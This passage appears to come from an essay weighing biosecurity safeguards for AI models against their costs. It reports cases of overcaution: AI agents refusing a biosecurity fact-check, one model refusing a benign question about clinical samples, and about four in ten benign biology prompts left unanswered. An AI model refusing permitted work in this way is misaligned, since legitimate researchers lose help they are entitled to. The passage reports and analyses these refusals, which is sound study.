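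METR points out that safeguards such as classifiers probably take months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to show uplift will not have them ready in time. It therefore separates the decision to build safeguards from the decision to use them, and argues that building should start first. It adds that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts if a later trial has alarming results. A company cannot do this after an irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights, so a null result needs to be stronger to justify one.

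### The costs of precaution

The opposing argument is that safeguards cause problems every day, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never occur. Many of those problems affect biologists. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using a group of AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model he tried eventually refused because of the subject, and he went back to checking by hand.

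bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports a similar problem with a question about removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Four leading models with downloadable weights all answered, and a molecular biologist gave the best of their reports 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This is a single question with a single grader, but it raises a serious objection. If other models will answer, a refusal sends legitimate users elsewhere and may not stop a determined attacker either.

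SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) provides broader evidence from 542 prompts that specialists wrote and sorted by risk. In early November 2026, the share of benign biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%, which still left about four in ten unanswered.

These costs belong in k. Only the harm that safeguards would prevent counts as a loss from leaving them out. If k is 10 when safeguards prevent all of the harm, it falls to 1 when they prevent only a tenth, and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. For the reader at 28%, safeguards are worthwhile only if k is above 2.6. But if k is set so large that no possible null result could change the decision, running the trial is pointless.

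The objection is strongest against broad refusals. BioTIER's categories suggest a narrower policy of restricting a small set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, giving verified researchers access to riskier biomedical work, and answering everything else. This policy would hinder biologists far less, so a lower probability of uplift would justify it.
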